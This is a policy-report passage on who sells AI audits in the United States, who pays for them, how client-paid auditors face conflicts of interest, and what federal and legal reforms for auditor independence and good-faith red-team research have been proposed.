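SB 53 and the RAISE Act require frontier developers to disclose outside assessments but not to undergo audits, so a federal override would remove those disclosure duties. The six companies could still hire auditors under the accord, but state law would no longer require them to reveal how extensively outsiders had examined a new model. If Congress instead wrote the accord's third layer into federal law, the effect would depend heavily on whether the law also defined an independent auditor. A federal law that copied the accord's wording and overrode the states could leave the public with less information than SB 53 provides now.

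## Who sells AI audits in the United States and who pays

No single profession does AI audits, whether for a company that must hire an outside auditor under the White House accord or for an employer that needs a bias audit for New York City. Accountants, certifiers, bias auditors, lawyers and small research groups all offer services they call audits, assessments or assurance.

| Type of provider | Examples | What they deliver | Who usually buys | Documented price or size |
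|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and certification firms | KPMG, EY, Schellman, BSI | Signed opinions, certificates, advice on controls | Companies that build or use AI | Fees rarely public |
| Bias auditors | BABL AI, DCI Consulting, ORCAA | Impact ratios, or a review of who could be harmed | Hiring-software vendors and employers | $104,465 for a university team's audit of pymetrics |
| Law firms | Relman Colfax | Legal analysis combined with statistics | Lenders and employers | Up to $1.75 million for the Upstart monitorship |
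| Non-profit evaluators | METR, Transluce, SecureBio | Tests of frontier models, reviews of safety reports | Frontier developers, sometimes without a fee | 21 to 50 staff at METR |
| Health AI testers and accreditors | BeeKeeper AI, URAC | Tests on hospital data, or accreditation | Health systems and their suppliers | Fees rarely public |

The two prices are known only because the parties published their contracts. They are hard to compare because pymetrics paid for a few months' work on its code, while Upstart's figure was a maximum for several years of work on a model in use.

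### Accountants and certifiers

In June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC said they were preparing to sell AI assurance (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products*). They hoped their reputation in financial auditing would win them work assessing systems such as self-driving cars and cancer-detection programs. Kissin compares the potential income to what the firms gained when companies began paying for assurance of their environmental and social reporting.

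KPMG markets its AI assurance to boards and executives. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, the services build on platforms from Microsoft, ServiceNow and Cranium. EY's *Assurance Services* page offers directors guidance on the White House accord, along with an article on "readiness assessments", which look for gaps in controls before a client's AI goes live. These assessments can prepare a company for an audit, but they don't give outsiders a conclusion they can rely on.

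Large accounting firms have trained staff, procedures for weighing evidence and enough money to pay damages. They also earn a lot from consulting. A firm that installs Microsoft's software for clients has a reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft, which is a conflict of interest if it later audits a Microsoft product. Specialist certifiers such as Schellman have less of this problem but depend more on income from certificates.

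### Bias auditors and law firms

Bias auditors are mostly small firms, and New York City's law created a standard audit for them to sell. Once the auditor has clean data, the impact ratios take little time to calculate, so the cost depends mainly on how hard it is to get the data from the vendor. The city's weak enforcement has limited this market. If only a small share of employers buy audits, auditors have more reason to keep each client happy.

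Law firms can offer confidentiality, because attorney-client privilege may keep statisticians' findings out of court when a company's lawyer hires them to help give legal advice. A company might therefore agree to a more thorough test than it would if someone could use the results to sue it. BNH.AI, which opened in Washington in 2020, was an early law firm run jointly by lawyers and data scientists. The public usually learns nothing from privileged audits, so Relman Colfax's published reports on Upstart are unusual.

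### Non-profit evaluators

Non-profit groups do much of the outside testing of frontier models, and they often specialise. Transluce concentrates on white-box methods and SecureBio on biological risks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. In December 2025, Transluce and SecureBio founded the AI Evaluator Forum with METR, RAND and four others to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and forbids fees that depend on the result.

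Philanthropy pays for much of this work. FAR.AI, which tests models and does safety research, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which also funds the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

AVERI campaigns for audits and works on standards but does not carry out audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher and was lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The $13 million target comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs. One of AVERI's funders, the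 AI Underwriting Company, would benefit if more companies needed audits.

Grants free an evaluator from needing a developer's fee, but not from needing the developer's permission to see anything confidential.

### The health AI laboratories that never opened

Hospitals nearly got a national network of laboratories to test AI tools before purchase. Leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, proposed these "assurance labs" at the end of 2023. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 labs and said at least 32 companies were interested.

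In October 2024, CHAI (2024) published draft rules for certifying AI assurance labs and promised final ones by the end of April 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that at CHAI's meeting in Las Vegas that October, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the labs' main customers would be, who would pay, and how labs would disclose conflicts of interest.

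The plan collapsed early in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that Anderson now considers the plan a misstep. He had expected doctors and nurses to want tools tested before purchase, but they cared more about monitoring the ones already in use. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

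CHAI then turned to "assurance resource providers", mostly companies that help hospitals manage their AI. One of them, BeeKeeper AI, does roughly what a lab would have done. The Icahn and Morehouse medical schools supply it with patient data, and vendors run their heart-failure models on de-identified records in a secure environment. BeeKeeper AI can then compare the models.

CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* gives developers considerable influence over this kind of testing. The provider checks that its performance report meets parameters the developer has approved, and publishing the results is optional. A hospital may not learn how a model performs on frail patients if the developer did not approve that measure.

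Political opposition made a revival of the labs less likely. In October 2025, two senior health officials in the Trump administration accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and said they would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after that. But by Anderson's account, the labs had failed months earlier, so the officials' criticism cannot explain the failure. The lack of a paying customer is a better explanation. In February 2026, CHAI asked its partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified.

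Other organisations have filled parts of the gap:

- The American Heart Association is developing a smaller lab with the company Dandelion Health to validate AI that predicts heart disease.
- URAC, which accredits health organisations, now accredits developers and users of health AI. URAC's *Health Care AI in 2026* names Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx as the first to qualify.
- The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, offers a voluntary certification for health organisations that does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.
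- The National Institutes of Health ran pilots for a shared assurance lab for researchers. NIH says that investigators without standard methods often build costly tools of their own that duplicate each other.

None of these would have given Michigan Medicine an independent test of its sepsis tool in 2021. A hospital in the same position today would probably still have to test the tool itself.

### Where demand comes from

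Legal duties create the most dependable demand for AI audits, and they differ widely between states. Illinois now requires an audit of AI developers, though *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. A Massachusetts bill would give independent verification organisations early access to models and the power to question developers. Connecticut has approved a pilot for up to five independent bodies, apparently of the same kind, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. Colorado, by contrast, has sharply reduced what its AI law requires of developers and deployers.

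Business customers can demand an audit in a contract, as many already demand a SOC 2 report. This works when the customer is large or when sellers without a certificate lose business. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this with Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers buy its safety certificates because customers avoid products that lack trusted outside testing.

Government is also a customer. In 2024, Goodman recommended that federal suppliers and grant recipients adopt sound assurance practices for any AI they use in that work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that agencies require an audit at a stated level before buying AI for areas such as health and defence. Such a rule would apply only to developers that want government contracts.

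Insurers could make an audit a condition of cover or charge less to companies that have one. Brundage told Kahn that insurance was "moving quickly". Some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. Many general policies are still unclear about whether they cover it, so a company may see no financial benefit in an audit until its insurer refuses a claim. Insurers also care only about losses they would have to pay, so if a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer has little financial reason to distinguish a $50 million disaster from a $5 billion one.

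Investors have a similar interest. Brundage argued that once a leading AI company went public, its investors might sue if the share price fell because of a risk the company had never had audited. Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press, so the argument now applies to at least one frontier developer.

Finally, companies may buy audits because they have voluntarily pledged to. The accord could create six large contracts by the end of December, but a company that regretted its promise could buy a smaller audit the following year, so it is risky for an auditor to hire many permanent staff because of the accord.

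### Estimates of the market's size

No reliable figure exists for what US companies spend on independent AI audits. Published figures mostly cover "AI governance", which includes software that companies use to list their models, store documents or monitor performance.

Commercial research firms disagree even about the size of this broader market. For 2024, Grand View Research estimated global sales of about $228 million, and MarketsandMarkets estimated about $891 million, almost four times as much. Both figures include software and services. For software alone, Gartner expects companies to spend $492 million on AI governance platforms in 2026 and more than $1 billion in 2030. Forrester forecast $15.8 billion for AI governance software in 2030.

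Much of the gap between the estimates probably arises because firms define the market differently. A narrow estimate might include only products sold as AI governance platforms, while a broad one might add tools for privacy, data management and monitoring. The firms sell the full reports, so outsiders can rarely check the calculations, and a report is easier to sell if it describes a fast-growing market. Some reports on "AI audit" instead measure accountants' use of AI to audit company accounts.

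The *AI Governance Vendor Report* from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, explains that its earlier map of vendors put "assurance and tools" in one group and services, compliance and advice in the other. Someone using that map could not tell an auditor from a company that sells monitoring software.

The UK government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance goods and services, employed about 12,600 people and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of them, or 16%, specialised in AI assurance. A similar US count would be useful, but it would need to separate independent audits from tools and advice.

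*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund at least quarterly public reports on the number and quality of audits. A regulator would learn more from the number of completed audits, with the auditor and scope of each, than from another forecast in dollars.

### Surveys of auditors, tools and buyers

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini made the first broad survey of algorithm auditing in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They listed 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithm audits, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of key findings, and some form of evaluation or accreditation for auditors. The respondents knew the work well, but many would also gain from a law requiring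 more audits.

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024). The audits the interviewees described followed roughly the same stages as financial audits, but most lacked strong involvement by affected people, clear measures of success and reporting to outsiders. They focused mostly on bias, privacy and explainability.

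Audit tools have similar gaps. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued about 400 tools. Many of the tools helped set standards or evaluate systems, but few helped auditors discover harms or use their findings to press for change. An auditor of the refund assistant could easily find software to compare refusal rates, but would have more trouble finding a tool to gather accounts from customers who gave up without complaining.

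More recent surveys of buyers are less informative about audits, and neither of the following figures counts independent audits. In a 2025 survey of more than 670 people from 45 countries by IAPP and the software company Credo AI, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. That could mean anything from a meeting about a new policy to an annual independent audit. Later that year, EY surveyed 975 executives at large companies in 21 countries, and 99% reported some financial loss from AI-related risks. The executives estimated their own losses, and EY sells services to reduce those risks.

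Evidence on the supply of auditors is mostly anecdotal, but it points to a shortage. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff a system like the one proposed in Massachusetts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If he is right, a small firm can't audit a frontier developer alone.

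### When the client chooses and pays

In most of these markets, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and even a fixed fee can give the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 a year and expects a 90% chance of being rehired after a favourable report and a 40% chance after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report then reduces the auditor's expected revenue by $250,000 in the next year alone.

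The client can also look for a more lenient auditor before signing a contract. In New York City's market, for example, one auditor passed tools despite very large gaps in the data. A more careful competitor might have lost the work by refusing to do so.

Advocates of AI audits often point to financial auditing, where the client also pays. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that AI auditors will act like accounting firms. But financial auditing has safeguards that AI auditing lacks. Listed companies must have an audit, so they can't cancel the audit to avoid an unwelcome finding. The auditor works from detailed accounting rules, investors can sue, and a public board inspects the auditor's files.

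Even so, financial audits often fall short. In its 2024 inspections, the US accounting oversight board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it examined. The rate was 20% at the four largest firms. The board selects many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after years of audits. Accountants make these mistakes despite detailed rules and regular inspections. AI auditors have neither, so they are unlikely to do better.

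The four largest accounting firms audit about 90% of the biggest US-listed companies, according to *Who Audits Public Companies?* (2026). The market for frontier AI audits could be even more concentrated because it has only a handful of clients. If an auditor could earn no more than 15% of its income from one client, it would need at least seven clients (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). Only six companies signed the accord, so even an auditor that worked for all of them would need other business.

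Credit ratings are a closer comparison in one respect, because a bond's issuer pays for a rating that other people rely on, just as a software vendor pays for an audit that job applicants or customers rely on. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did in the early 1970s, when Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to about the same level as Moody's.

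This is good evidence that who pays can affect a judgement even when the rating agency wants to protect its reputation. AI audits may be even more vulnerable, because a careless bond rating can be exposed when the bond pays out or defaults, but applicants rejected by biased software rarely find out about the bias.

### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reports a field experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that had to commission pollution audits. The experiment tested a remedy for the ordinary system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it.

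The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive. The method would suit New York City's bias audits better than frontier audits, because another auditor could recalculate an impact ratio from the same data in a few hours. Such a check would have caught the audit based on random scores.

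*Frontier AI Auditing* mentions several forms of pooled funding: a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or by business customers in high-risk sectors. If each of the six accord companies paid $10 million a year into a fund, the fund could support about 130 people at AVERI's planned cost per person. The sum would be small for these companies, but a levy needs someone with the authority to collect it, and companies would argue about who should pay more. The paper recommends no particular model because evidence is scarce, though it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

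Assigning auditors also faces political resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required only that a study come first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system. Opponents fairly argue that random assignment may send an inexperienced auditor to a difficult client. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by choosing at random from a short list of auditors qualified for that type of system.

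### Rotation, licensing and liability

Rotating auditors limits how friendly they can become with a client. US accounting rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change after five years, although the firm can stay. Familiarity is a greater risk if auditors work inside the developer's offices, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

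But embedded auditors learn things that visitors miss. Chiodo himself says that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. A sensible compromise would keep some staff in place but change the person who signs the report. Changing the whole firm every few years would be harder, because few firms could take over.

Licensing could exclude incompetent auditors and let a regulator revoke the licences of dishonest ones. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market. Strict licences could have that effect by reducing the number of auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several levels of accreditation, with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under an accredited lead, so licensing need not shut out small research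 groups.

Legal liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful no matter who pays the fee, but too much liability could drive auditors away. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 for examining a model that could cause $500 million in damage. If the auditor could be liable for the full amount, a 0.1% chance of losing such a case would create an expected loss equal to the fee. A large accounting firm might accept that risk or insure against it, but a non-profit with 20 staff probably could not. The developer might also sue over an honest but unfavourable report that hurt its share price.

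A law could protect auditors from liability if they follow agreed standards, while leaving careless auditors open to claims. The protection has to be narrow, or neither the developer nor the auditor might be liable for harm within the audit's scope. Capping the auditor's liability at several times the audit fee would be simpler, but badly harmed people would then depend on suing the developer.

Of these remedies, pooled fees with assigned auditors and spot checks have the best experimental support. But they need a public body to run them, and a voluntary audit has none. Under the accord, a multi-year contract that the chief executive can't cancel would weaken the auditor's incentive to please management.

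### Federal proposals for auditor standards

For several years, federal agencies and legislators have considered setting standards for auditors. NTIA's 2024 report, written after the agency received more than 1,400 comments, recommended that federal agencies develop guidelines for designing AI audits and certifying auditors. According to Goodman, it also proposed compulsory independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, a national registry of audits, and public support such as test data, computing power and prizes for finding flaws. NTIA had no power to require companies to adopt these proposals.

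Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, introduced the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI Act, or VET AI Act, in July 2024. The bill would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assurance of AI. An advisory committee would recommend qualifications for the people and organisations that provide this assurance, and NIST would study whether the country has enough of them.

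The bill did not pass in that Congress. It would fill a gap in the Playbook, which includes questions about "independent third parties" but does not define the term. But it would not change who pays for audits or require anyone to buy one, so a company could ignore the guidelines or hire the most lenient auditor that met them.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the proposed federal FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

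*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an oversight body that would go further than voluntary guidelines, with standards approved by the government. Its inspectors could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reached the same conclusion. The body would need board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, or the firms it supervised might gain control of it. Creating it would take legislation, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

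### Researchers who audit without permission

Some auditors have no client. The journalists who studied COMPAS and the advocates who requested loan quotes from Upstart did not ask the companies' permission. They were independent in the strictest sense, but researchers like them can face legal threats or lose their accounts because companies' terms of service often forbid automated testing or invented identities.

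The main federal law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination. A federal court concluded that breaking a public website's terms of service would not by itself be a crime under the act. In 2022 the Justice Department said that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, and that creating fake accounts on hiring or housing websites did not on its own justify federal charges.

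These decisions reduce the risk of prosecution but don't stop a company from suing or closing an account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Copyright law can also hinder research because it restricts bypassing technical locks on software. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to support an exemption for research into AI bias and similar problems, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of accounts.

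Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would stop a developer from suing researchers who test its systems in good faith, and a technical one would stop it from suspending their accounts. Developers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, which is a reasonable concern when a test involves asking a model for help with a cyberattack. *Frontier AI Auditing* would limit protection to people who report flaws responsibly, do not misuse sensitive information and can show afterwards that they followed the rules.

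Without waiting for Congress, a developer could publish what outsiders may test, give them a way to report findings and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who find security flaws. The refund assistant's vendor could let researchers send pairs of invented requests to a copy of the live system, so that the tests would not affect anyone's real refund.
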